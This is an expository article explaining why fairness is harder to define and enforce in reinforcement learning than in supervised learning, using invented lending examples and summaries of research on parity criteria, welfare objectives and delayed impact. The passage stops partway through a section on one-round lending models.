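# Why fairness is harder to define and enforce in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning

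## Fair prediction and sequential decisions: the background

Fairness in machine learning is a field of computer science that studies decisions about people based on statistical predictions, such as who gets a loan, a job interview, a university place, or release before trial. Its researchers translate moral and legal ideas of equal treatment into mathematical conditions and build systems that meet them. Most of their work is on supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict a label, such as whether a borrower repays, from past examples that carry the label. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a program makes a sequence of decisions, each of which changes the circumstances of the next, and searches for a rule that does well over the whole sequence.

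Lending can be treated as a separate prediction problem for each application, but it is also a sequential decision problem, because borrowers come back with credit records that depend partly on the bank's earlier decisions. The separate-prediction view still dominates. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) note in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* that researchers commonly weigh performance against fairness on a historical dataset, even though each lending rule is later applied to a population it helped to shape. *Simulating Eutopia* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) argues that even most work on long-term fairness assumes a passive environment and measures disparity in instantaneous predictions.

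### What fair supervised learning takes for granted

A supervised fairness study starts from a table with one row per person, listing the person's features, group and label. The researcher assumes that the rows come from the same fixed population that the classifier will serve. The classifier makes one decision per row, and the label does not depend on that decision. Before training, the researcher sets aside some rows as a test set and uses the results on them to predict how the classifier will behave in use. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe this as analysis of "a snapshot of reality".

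*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) identifies three more assumptions in how researchers score such classifiers. Researchers evaluate each decision separately, although refusing a loan to one member of a family may affect whether another can repay. They evaluate decisions symmetrically, so refusing one person a loan for education counts the same as refusing another a loan of similar size for a holiday home. They also evaluate decisions simultaneously, in a batch, which doesn't account for people changing in response. The paper adds that checking only applicants can miss unfairness in how people came to apply.

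### Four definitions of fairness

D = 1 means the application is approved, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and G is the applicant's group, A or B.

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro objected that a lender can satisfy this by approving the good risks in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, so long as the percentages match. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates. They proposed two alternatives that take the outcome into account. Equal opportunity compares only people who would repay:

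P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who would default:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

An invented lender with 100 applicants in each group shows how the definitions come apart.

| | Group A | Group B | Definition that requires equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 | |
| Would default | 40 | 60 | |
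| Approved, would repay | 48 | 32 | |
| Approved, would default | 8 | 12 | |
| Share of all applicants approved | 56% | 44% | Demographic parity |
| Share of repayers approved | 80% | 80% | Equal opportunity, equalized odds |
| Share of defaulters approved | 20% | 20% | Equalized odds |
| Share of approved who repay | 86% | 73% | Predictive parity |

This lender satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds but violates demographic parity by twelve points.

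Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from a metric d(x, x′), a number between 0 and 1 that states how different two people are for the task at hand. The classifier M gives each person a probability of each outcome, and it must satisfy

distance(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

for every pair. With a yes-or-no decision, and the usual statistical distance on the left, the condition limits the gap between two approval probabilities. If an applicant in group A and one in group B lie 0.05 apart, and the first has a 70% chance of approval, the second must have a chance between 65% and 75%. Everything then hangs on the metric. Dwork and colleagues imagine that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, and they count justifying its availability among the most challenging parts of their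 framework. They also proved that individual fairness brings demographic parity with it only when the metric places the two groups, taken as wholes, close together.

The last row of the table points to a conflict that no amount of engineering removes. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that rates criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, gave high-risk ratings to Black defendants who did not reoffend nearly twice as often as to comparable white defendants. The developer replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups, which is predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right about the numbers. In lending terms, if p is the share of a group that would repay and v the share of its approved applicants who do, then

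share of defaulters approved = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × share of repayers approved

If p differs between groups and v is equal, at least one of the other two shares must differ. In the table, raising group B's v from 73% to 86% while still approving 80% of its repayers would mean approving about 9% of its defaulters, against 20% in group A. Base rates also differed in the COMPAS data, where 51% of one group and 39% of the other reoffended. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the general version for scores. Scores are calibrated within groups if, for example, 70% of the people given a score of 0.7 in each group turn out positive. Calibrated scores can have the same average for both groups' positives and the same average for both groups' negatives only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictor is perfect.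 Relaxing the three conditions does not help much, because meeting them all approximately requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. Whoever builds a supervised learner therefore still has to choose a definition of fairness, and someone will have a reasonable complaint about the choice.

### Building a constraint into a classifier

Once someone has chosen a fairness condition, meeting it is fairly routine. The simplest method keeps the trained model and changes only the threshold for approval. Suppose a model gives each applicant a score and the lender approves everyone above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the share of repayers approved falls smoothly from 100% to zero, so for any target share the lender can find a threshold for each group that achieves it. That gives equal opportunity, and the lender then picks the most profitable target. Equalized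 odds is harder to meet because one threshold per group rarely equalizes the approval rates of both repayers and defaulters. Hardt and colleagues solve this by using two thresholds in a group. The lender approves everyone above the upper one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and approves those in between at random with a fixed probability.

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" tested these rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, using a hypothetical lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default. The lender kept 92.8% of the maximum profit under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. It kept 99.3% with a single score threshold for all races, but Black applicants who would not have defaulted were then much less likely to qualify than white applicants who would not have defaulted.

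The other main approach enforces the fairness condition during training. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, look for the classifier with the fewest errors among those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, such as "group A's approval rate exceeds the overall rate by at most one point". They search over randomised classifiers, which choose an ordinary classifier for each decision according to fixed probabilities. If a randomised classifier uses h₁ 70% of the time and h₂ otherwise, its error and approval rates are 70–30 weighted averages of the rates for h₁ and h₂. Both the objective and the constraints are then linear in the probabilities, so the problem has no local optima that are worse than the best solution.

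The algorithm trains a classifier, measures how far it is from meeting each constraint, and raises a multiplier on any constraint that fails. For demographic parity, the multiplier adds a penalty to approvals in the group with too many and subtracts one from approvals in the group with too few. If the groups are the same size, adding 0.1 in one means subtracting 0.1 in the other. The algorithm then retrains with the new penalties and repeats, and the final lottery averages over all the rounds. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the result comes close to the lowest error any fair classifier in the family could reach, with a remaining violation that typically shrinks like one over the square root of the number of examples in a group. The method is now available off the shelf. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) documents a version in the software toolkit AIF360, where the user enters a bound and the gap between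 two groups is no more than twice that bound.

Each constraint compares averages over sets of people, such as everyone in group A or all the repayers in group B, and the method requires that the classifier have no influence on who belongs to those sets. The method therefore doesn't cover predictive parity, which averages over approved applicants, because the classifier decides who is approved.

An auditor can check a finished classifier for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds by counting the people in the test set by group, decision and outcome. Each of these has two possible values, so there are eight counts. In the table, group A has 48 repayers approved and 12 refused, and 8 defaulters approved and 32 refused; the corresponding counts for group B are 32, 8, 12 and 48. The auditor doesn't need access to the model or its features. Checking individual fairness, however,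 also requires the similarity metric. Sample size is the main worry. With 40 repayers in group B, their 80% approval rate has a standard error of about six points. Agarwal and colleagues held out a quarter of each of their datasets, which covered income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations, and measured violations there. Almost all the methods they compared reduced disparity substantially with little loss of accuracy, except on Dutch census data.

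### The lender as a Markov decision process

When applicants can return, the lender makes repeated decisions, and the standard model for these is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has states, actions, rewards, and probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019) set one up for a bank in *Fairness with Dynamics*. For the lender, a state consists of an applicant's group and credit score, and the actions are to approve or refuse. Srinivasan (2020) describes the usual transitions in *ML-fairness-gym*, a Google toolkit for simulating such systems. A repayment raises the score and a default lowers it, and the two groups start from different distributions of scores.

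How a loan refusal affects the applicant's credit score is a modelling choice. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), by Liu and colleagues, leaves the score unchanged, on the grounds that a denied credit inquiry hurts little compared with a default. Wen and colleagues let a refusal lower the score, since someone refused by a bank may turn to more expensive credit and become less able to repay.

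A small version of the lending problem, with three score levels, is enough to introduce the terms. The lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so a single loan breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. Refusing a loan earns nothing and leaves the applicant's score unchanged. The chance of repayment depends only on the score, but most of group A starts at the high level and most of group B at the middle level.

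| Score | Chance of repayment | Lender's expected reward from a loan | Score after repayment | Score after default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | −1.50 | Middle | Low |
| Middle | 78% | −0.10 | High | Low |
| High | 95% | +0.75 | High | Middle |

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state; "approve at high, refuse otherwise" is an example. The return is the sum of discounted rewards over time. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a profit of 1 on an applicant's next loan is worth 0.9 today. The lender wants the policy with the highest expected return.

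To compare actions in a given state, the lender needs the Q-value. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the Q-function of a policy as the expected long-term return from taking a given action first and following the policy afterwards. If that policy is the best possible one, the result is the optimal Q-function, and "Q-value" from here on means a value of that function. Take a middle-score applicant who will apply twice. Approving loses 0.10 on average now, but with probability 0.78 the applicant returns with a high score and brings an expected 0.75; an applicant who defaulted returns with a low score, and the lender refuses. The Q-value of approving is therefore

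−0.10 + 0.9 × 0.78 × 0.75 ≈ 0.43

Refusing has a Q-value of zero, because the applicant comes back with the same middle score and the last loan would lose money too. A classifier trained to evaluate single loans refuses this applicant and most of group B, whereas a lender that plans ahead approves the applicant.

The occupancy measure records where a policy spends its time. *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as the normalised discounted probability of visiting each pair of state and action:

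d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. Suppose a middle-score applicant applies indefinitely to a lender who refuses everyone with a score below high. The score never moves, so the pair (middle, refuse) has occupancy 1. If the lender approves at middle instead, that pair's occupancy drops to 0. The pair (middle, approve) gets 0.1 from the first application, plus a little each time the score later returns to middle, and the rest goes to pairs with high or low scores. The expected return is the sum of each pair's reward times its occupancy, divided by 1 − γ.

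The occupancy measure determines how much each kind of case counts in an average, as the test set did for the classifier. A lender that changes its policy also changes these weights, whereas changing a classifier does not change its test set. Agarwal and colleagues' method requires that the classifier have no influence on whom the averages cover, and this condition fails when the averages are taken over later applicants sorted by credit score.

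### The lender's reward and the applicant's benefit

Wen and colleagues measure loan applicants' outcomes separately from the bank's. In their model, the bank's reward is its expected profit minus a penalty for risk, while an applicant scores 1 if offered a loan and 0 otherwise. The bank maximises its reward subject to a fairness constraint on the applicants' scores. Here, "reward" always means the decision-maker's gain, and "benefit" means the gain of the person the decision is about.

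The same loan can reduce the lender's reward and benefit the applicant. Approving a middle-score applicant lowers the lender's immediate reward by 0.10. The applicant's benefit is 1 if benefit means access to credit, or 0.56 of a score level on average if it means credit standing.

Static definitions also contain a choice of benefit, though it is less visible. Valdrighi and colleagues make it explicit by assigning applicants a penalty for certain decisions and comparing the average penalty across groups. Penalizing every refusal yields demographic parity, while penalizing only refusals of people who would have repaid yields a variant of equal opportunity. The lender in the first table satisfies the original definition by approving 80% of repayers in both groups, but it wrongly refuses 12 people in group A and 8 in group B, so the average penalty differs. When all decisions happen at once,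 such differences amount to a few points in an audit. When applicants return to the lender, the effects of each choice of benefit accumulate differently over time.

Set against the assumptions of fair supervised learning, the lender breaks these:

- Fixed population: repayments and defaults move credit scores, so the lender's policy helps determine who applies next and with what record.
- One decision per person: applicants return, and an early approval or refusal affects later ones.
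- Decisions judged separately: a loan that loses money on its own can be the right one over two applications.
- Known labels: the lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.
- A held-out test set: the stored rows reflect the old policy, and a new policy would have produced different ones.

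## What should be equal: decisions, total benefit or final condition

A lender that decides once can equalise approval rates between two groups. If it decides repeatedly, it can also equalise the total benefit each group receives or each group's final condition. Achieving one of these kinds of equality doesn't ensure the others.

### Two policies over three rounds

In this invented example, groups A and B have 100 members each, and everyone applies in all three rounds. A repaid loan adds 10 points to the borrower's credit score, a default subtracts 20, and a refusal changes nothing. Group A starts with a mean score of 59. In every round the lender approves 60 members of group A, 50 of whom repay and 10 of whom default, so the group's mean rises by (50 × 10 − 10 × 20)/100 = 3 points. Group B starts with a mean score of 50, and only 30 of its members can repay.

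Policy P also approves 60 members of group B in every round. Thirty repay and 30 default, so the group's mean falls by 3 points each time. In the first round, policy Q approves only the 30 who can repay. We assume that a round without defaults leaves enough money in the group to make 30 more members able to repay, so Q approves 60 in the second round and 90 in the third, and all of them repay.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total | Total discounted at γ = 0.9 |
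|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, approval rate (P and Q) | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.626 |
| Group A, mean score (P and Q) | 59 | 62 | 65 | 68 | | |
| Group B, approval rate under P | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.626 |
| Group B, mean score under P | 50 | 47 | 44 | 41 | | |
| Group B, approval rate under Q | | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.569 |
| Group B, mean score under Q | 50 | 53 | 59 | 68 | | |

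### Equal decisions at every step

A stepwise constraint applies a static definition separately at each time t. For demographic parity it reads

P(Dₜ = 1 | G = A) = P(Dₜ = 1 | G = B) for every t

Policy P passes this test, but Policy Q fails it by 0.3 in the first round and again, in the other direction, in the third. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a general form of the test, in which the policy must keep |μₜ(A) − μₜ(B)| ≤ ω at every step t, where μₜ(g) is group g's average benefit at step t and ω is a small tolerance.

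The case for the stepwise constraint is that each round's decisions affect particular people. Someone refused a loan in round one gains nothing from more generous lending in round three if the later loan goes to a neighbour. The law can also require equal treatment at the time of each decision. Hu, Lear and Zhang (2024), in *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of constraint short-term fairness. They cite American rules against employment discrimination as a reason to enforce it throughout, even while the system is still learning.

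The argument against it is that group B's score under policy P falls in every round while the lender passes every test. Hu and colleagues likewise find that when a bank sets different thresholds for two groups to equalise its approvals, the gap between the groups' credit scores may not narrow at all. Switching from demographic parity to equal opportunity doesn't remove the problem. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (Schwöbel and Remmers, 2022) describes a bank that lends only to the wealthy, who can draw on other income if an investment fails. The bank's decisions are highly accurate, yet people born into poorer families never get a loan to start a business. Schwöbel and Remmers object more generally to formal criteria that leave out how a group came to be in its position and how a decision will affect it.

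### Equal totals

Return parity compares what the groups receive over the whole process. With bₜ for the benefit at step t, group g's expected return is

J(g) = E[Σₜ γᵗ bₜ | G = g]

and return parity requires |J(A) − J(B)| ≤ ε. Chi, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, proposed it. They give each group its own MDP. The two MDPs share states, actions and a discount factor, but the groups may start in different states and respond differently to the same action. In a recommender system, for example, the return could measure users' satisfaction, and parity would mean similar satisfaction in both groups over the long run.

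If approval is the benefit, policy Q gives both groups a total of 1.8 without discounting. At γ = 0.9, group A gets 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486 = 1.626 and group B gets 0.3 + 0.54 + 0.729 = 1.569, a gap of 0.057. Q therefore satisfies return parity if the tolerance is 0.1 but not if it is 0.05.

Return parity lets the lender be cautious with a group early on and make up for it later, which suits a relationship where early defaults do lasting damage. But sometimes no policy can achieve it. Chi and colleagues prove this with two states that nobody can leave. One gives a reward of c(1 − γ) per step, for a discounted total of c, and the other gives nothing. If one group starts in the first state and the other group in the second, the gap is c under every policy. Wen and colleagues also show that a policy with equal totals may not exist, but they identify a case where one always does. If the benefit depends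 only on the decision, as when every approval counts as 1, the lender can equalize the totals by approving everyone with the same probability, regardless of their state.

Chi and colleagues also bound the gap by three differences between the groups: their rewards in the same state, how the policy treats them in that state, and how they are distributed across states. If the groups have the same policy and rewards, only the third difference remains, and it depends on where the groups started and how they have moved since.

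Policy P shows the other weakness, because it gives both groups the same total of approvals, whatever the discount factor, but leaves them 27 points apart.

### Equal condition at the end

State parity concerns the groups' position at some late time T. With X for the credit score, the strict version is

P(X_T = x | G = A) = P(X_T = x | G = B) for every score x

Hu and colleagues define long-term fairness this way and measure the distance between the two distributions as the average amount people's scores would have to change to turn one into the other. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) compares only the means, which must differ by no more than a set bound. Policy Q meets this requirement because both groups reach a mean of 68. It may still fail the strict version, because ten members of group A default in each round and nobody in group B does, which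 can leave group A with more very low scores.

A group can improve while the gap between it and another group grows. "Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" (Liu et al., 2018) measures the change in the disadvantaged group's mean score. If group B's mean rose from 50 to 55 while group A's rose from 59 to 68, group B would have improved by that measure, but the gap would have grown from 9 points to 13.

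Hu and colleagues favour state parity because it describes a state without historical disadvantages. They also presume that different short-term definitions of fairness become easier to satisfy together once a system reaches that state. The theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues partly supports this presumption, because equal base rates are one of the two cases in which its conflicting conditions can all hold. But equal scores bring equal base rates only if a given score means the same chance of repayment in both groups. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* proves that simple policies that prioritise raising scores sacrifice little of the decision-maker's utility.

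The main objection to state parity is that a lender can achieve it by making the better-off group worse off. It could run policy P and then approve enough bad risks in group A to bring that group's mean down to 41 as well. State parity also compares only the groups' final conditions, not how they reached them. Under Q, the lender refuses 70 members of group B in the first round, and any who drop out then never benefit from the later approvals.

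### Raising welfare instead of closing gaps

A welfare objective avoids levelling down by scoring the benefits themselves. Mandal and Gan (2022), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, compare three such objectives, which for two groups are as follows:

- Minimum welfare: min(J(A), J(B))
- Generalised Gini welfare: w₁ × (smaller return) + w₂ × (larger return), with w₁ ≥ w₂
- Nash welfare: J(A) × J(B)

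Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, give a case where the plain sum favors an unfair policy. A policy that gives one user 10 and another 0 has a higher sum than one that gives both 4, by 10 to 8. The second policy scores higher on minimum welfare (4 against 0), Nash welfare, which multiplies the users' benefits (16 against 0), and Gini welfare with weights of 0.7 on the worse-off user and 0.3 on the other (4 against 3). According to *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), putting all the Gini weight on the worst-off yields minimum welfare, and making each weight much larger than the next yields leximin, which settles ties among the worst-off by comparing the next worst-off.

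Mandal and Gan argue for Nash welfare from four axioms. A gain for one person that harms nobody else must raise the score. Swapping people's names must not matter. The ranking of two policies must depend only on the ratio of each person's benefit under one to their benefit under the other, so measuring one person's benefit in cents and another's in dollars doesn't change the ranking. The fourth axiom is a form of continuity. They prove that, apart from rescaling, only Nash welfare satisfies all four. Minimum welfare, for example, breaks the first because it stays the same when only the better-off gain. They also prove that the policy with the highest Nash welfare gives each of n people at least 1/n of what that person would get under the policy that is best for the worst-off.

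With two people, that guarantee is only a half, and Nash welfare allows large gaps. It ranks returns of 9 and 2 (product 18) above returns of 4 and 4 (product 16), which people who care about equality between groups may find hard to accept. A welfare objective also doesn't specify what to count. Policy P beats policy Q on discounted approvals, by both minimum welfare (1.626 against 1.569) and Nash welfare (2.64 against 2.55), but Q beats P on final scores, by both minimum welfare (68 against 41) and Nash welfare (4,624 against 2,788).

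When outcomes depend on chance, the designer must also choose whether to assess fairness on average returns or within each run. Suppose a policy tosses a coin and gives everything to one of two users, so their returns are either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. A second policy always gives both 0.45. The coin toss has expected returns of 0.5 each, so it satisfies return parity and has the higher Nash welfare if the designer averages first. If the designer computes welfare in each run and then averages, the coin toss scores zero. Fan and colleagues choose the second order to avoid calling a policy fair when it is unfair in every run. This makes optimisation much harder. They prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best policy for expected Nash welfare, whereas efficient methods exist for the welfare of expected returns. *Fair Prophets* (2026) finds a similar difference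 in a problem where a decision-maker divides a budget as opportunities arrive. Imbalances can offset each other across runs if only averages must balance, but if every run must balance, the right decision also depends on how much of the budget is left.

### Choosing the window and the discount

The result of auditing policy Q depends on when the audit takes place. After one round, group B has had half as many approvals per person as group A. After two rounds, it has had 0.9 per person to group A's 1.2, and after three the totals are equal. If Q kept approving 90% of group B in a fourth round, group B would be ahead by 2.7 to 2.4.

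Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, illustrate the same problem with 80,000 vaccine doses for two countries. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then the same to country B. Another sends each country 10,000 a month for four months. Both end with 40,000 doses each, but under the first plan country B waits two months for protection. They distinguish four times at which to assess fairness:

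- Long-term fairness: once, at the end.
- Periodic fairness: at regular intervals, such as every month.
- Anytime fairness: after every step.
- Bounded fairness: whenever a chosen event occurs, such as the delivery of another million doses.

The designer must then combine the assessments. Averaging them allows good months to offset bad ones, while taking the minimum means that the worst month alone determines the result for the whole process.

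Assessing fairness frequently protects people from long waits, but it can make a fairness standard impossible to meet. Researchers in fair division, who study how to share out goods, often use a standard called envy-freeness up to one item, under which nobody would prefer another person's bundle after some single item is removed from it. *Temporal Fair Division* (2026) studies allocations that must meet such standards after each item arrives, with each item going permanently to one person. If all future items are known in advance, this is always possible for two people, but *Minimizing Cumulative Envy in Allocating a Sequence of Items* (2026) reports that it is sometimes impossible for three or more.

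A fairness rule that works for one period may fail when the process repeats. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) develops "fairness shields", which override a system's decisions at the lowest possible cost so that the groups' treatment stays within a set bound at the end of a finite or repeating period. It gives a counterexample in which shields it calls static-fair are not periodically fair.

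The discount factor γ sets how much a delay matters. The gap between the groups' discounted approvals under Q is 0.3 × (1 − γ²), which is zero at γ = 1, 0.057 at γ = 0.9 and 0.225 at γ = 0.5. Discounting is reasonable because a loan or a vaccine is usually worth more now than later. But engineers often choose γ to reflect the lender's finances or to make the learning algorithm converge, and neither has much to do with how much waiting harms an applicant. Discounting also shrinks distant harms, so at γ = 0.9 a refusal fifty steps ahead counts about half a percent as much as a refusal today.

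### Whether past treatment counts

A designer who cares about totals needs to know how much each user has already received. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with two users and Gini welfare. The users have so far received 10 and 2, and the next action can give one more unit to either. Helping the second gives a welfare of 3w₁ + 10w₂, and helping the first gives 2w₁ + 11w₂. Since w₁, the weight on the smaller total, is larger than w₂, the second user should get the unit. If the users had received 2 and 10, the first should get it, even if everything else were the same. A policy that takes only the current state as input can't distinguish these cases.

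Alamdari and colleagues call such fairness non-Markovian because it depends on the history of states and actions. To handle this, they add a memory to the state. When doughnuts are shared among three children, the memory holds a tally for each child. If fairness is checked every p steps, it also holds a counter that restarts after p steps. An ordinary learning algorithm can then treat the fairness score as a reward. They prove that a finite memory is enough exactly when the measure of how well people are doing takes finitely many values and a finite automaton can compute its current value by reading the history step by step. A running total over an unlimited horizon does not meet these conditions, though in practice a process may stop before the memory becomes unmanageable.

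Their algorithm, FairQCM, gets extra training data from each real step by computing what the result would have been had the tallies been different. In a simulated doughnut shop with five customers, it reached higher Nash welfare than the other learning methods they tried. In a simulated bank with two groups of applicants, it kept the groups' loan totals closest together over 40 steps, and all the methods met the bank's 10% profit target.

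Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, object to remembering everything. Suppose Alice is the only participant for ten steps and Bob joins at the eleventh. A policy that equalises lifetime totals will give everything to Bob until he catches up, which penalises Alice for having been there first. They also prove that the memory needed for full totals grows with time for each person and exponentially with the number of people. They propose to let the past fade:

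Zₜ = γₚ Zₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here uₜ is what a person receives now, Zₜ is the remembered total, and γₚ lies between 0 and 1. At γₚ = 0 only the current step counts, and at γₚ = 1 all past steps count in full, so memory is complete. For values in between, memory fades and the remembered total stays bounded. For example, with γₚ = 0.9 and at most one unit per step, it never exceeds 10. In their experiments, a learner found fair policies with fading memory but failed to find them with complete memory as the horizon grew.

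Discounting the past gives later rounds more weight, the opposite of discounting the future. With γₚ = 0.9, policy Q's total after the third round is 1.626 for group A and 0.243 + 0.54 + 0.9 = 1.683 for group B. Group B is now ahead by 0.057, whereas the usual discount put it behind by the same amount.

Kumar and Yeoh defend fading memory partly because people tend to discount distant events and forgive old wrongs. That tendency is weak support for a rule about what a lender owes people. At γₚ = 0.9, a refusal loses about 90% of its weight in 22 rounds, whether or not anyone has made up for it. Kumar and Yeoh consider complete memory especially relevant to long-term healthcare and education funding, where addressing historical disparities matters most.

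### Fair actions and fair outcomes

All these definitions depend on how benefit is defined. Valdrighi and colleagues, for instance, set the applicant's utility to 1 whenever the decision matches the applicant's ability to repay, so refusing an applicant who would have defaulted counts as benefiting that applicant.

Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, separate fairness in what the decision-maker does from fairness in what follows. Let x be everything the decision-maker knows about a person apart from group membership. Action fairness requires that people with the same x face the same probability of each action in both groups. Outcome fairness requires that they have the same expected benefit:

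E[b | G = A, x] = E[b | G = B, x]

They give the example of a job-training programme that admits two groups equally, but fewer members of one group finish or find work because they more often lack transport or have to care for relatives. In data from an entrepreneurship programme, they found that one group had a nearly 20% lower probability of securing an internship than another. Car insurers can likewise charge two groups equal premiums but pay one group's claims less often or more slowly.

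Their setting is a single decision between two actions, which is enough to show when both kinds of fairness are possible. Suppose training gives members of group A an 80% chance of a job and members of group B a 60% chance, and without training everybody has a 20% chance. Any common admission rate above zero leaves group A better off, so the only policy that is fair in both senses is to train nobody. If only outcomes have to be equal, a better policy is to admit everyone in group B and two thirds of group A, which gives both groups a 60% chance. A common admission rate between zero and one can equalise outcomes only if group A does better under one action and group B does better under the other, or if the groups do equally well under both. Where the two aims conflict, Bian and colleagues look for policies where improving one kind of fairness would worsen the other. On the insurance and training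 data, their method was fairer by both measures than its competitors, with a modest loss of revenue.

A decision-maker can guarantee action fairness because it controls its decisions directly. Outcome fairness is closer to what people care about, but it makes a lender or training programme answerable for obstacles it didn't create, and it may require treating people with similar records differently. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) describes earlier work in which banning any direct influence of group membership on decisions could hinder long-term fairness, but its own analysis suggests that a short-term condition it calls benefit fairness need not conflict with that goal. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) measured fairness between groups and fairness between individuals over time in job hiring and fraud detection, and found that neither necessarily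 implies the other.

### One name for incompatible requirements

*Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) calls long-term fairness an umbrella term and notes that researchers often use "temporal", "sequential" and "dynamic" fairness interchangeably with it. The survey also includes meritocratic fairness, which forbids favouring a worse action over a better one and need not refer to groups. In the lending example, the same policy meets some requirements from this literature and violates others.

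| Requirement | Work that uses it | Gap under P | Gap under Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal benefit at every step (largest gap in approval rates) | Valdrighi and colleagues | 0 | 0.3 |
| Equal discounted totals (approvals, γ = 0.9) | Chi and colleagues, Wen and colleagues | 0 | 0.057 |
| Equal mean scores at the end | *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* | 27 points | 0 |

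The names of fairness criteria don't show which of these is being equalised, so a reader has to check the formula behind any claim of long-term fairness. Wen and colleagues call equality of discounted totals "demographic parity", the usual name for equal approval rates in a single round. Valdrighi and colleagues apply their stepwise formula both to approval rates among people who would repay and to the share of each group that would repay. The second use is a form of state parity at every step. They note that other researchers minimise cumulative disparity, which can be calculated in two ways. Adding the sizes of Q's gaps gives 0.3 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.6, while adding them with their signs gives zero. Some work compares ratios of totals instead.

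Schwöbel and Remmers recommend that designers state together the ethical goal, the formula that stands for it and the effects they expect over time. In the lending example, the outcome depends mostly on the expected effects. Policy Q succeeds only because a round without defaults makes 30 more members of group B able to repay. If the number able to repay stays at 30, Q's second round produces 30 defaults and its third produces 60. Group B's mean score then goes from 50 to 53, back to 50 and down to 41, which is where policy P would have left it.

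## How decisions change the population they are judged on

Borrowers' scores change when they repay or default, so a lender's earlier decisions affect the scores of the people it judges later. If the lender has retrained its model in the meantime, the training data also reflect those earlier decisions.

In the three-level lending example, suppose 100 members of group B start at the middle score, where 78% of borrowers repay. If a lender approves them all, on average 78 repay and rise to the high score, while 22 default and fall to the low score. If it then lends only to applicants with the high score, about 74 of the 78 repay and keep that score, and the other 4 drop back to the middle. A lender that keeps refusing all 100 faces the same middle-score applicants in every round. An auditor who arrives in the second round therefore finds very different populations at the two lenders, though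 both started with the same one.

More lending can lower a group's scores. Under policy P, group B's mean score fell by 3 points a round because half of its borrowers defaulted. Whether a fairness constraint also lowers a group's mean score depends on which extra people receive loans because of it.

### A model of one round

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, by Liu, Dean and colleagues, works this out for a single round of lending. Let π(x) be the share of a group with score x, τ(x) the probability that the lender approves someone with that score, and ρ(x) the probability that such a person repays, which is the same in both groups. Repayment changes the score by c₊ and default changes it by c₋, a negative number. A loan at score x therefore changes the borrower's score on average by

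Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

and the group's mean score changes by

Δμ = Σₓ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

The lender's expected profit on the loan has the same form, u(x) = u₊ρ(x) + u₋(1 − ρ(x)). Refused applicants add nothing to the sum. A researcher who thinks refusals do harm can add a term for them, and the main results hold as long as a profit-maximising lender still doesn't lower the mean.

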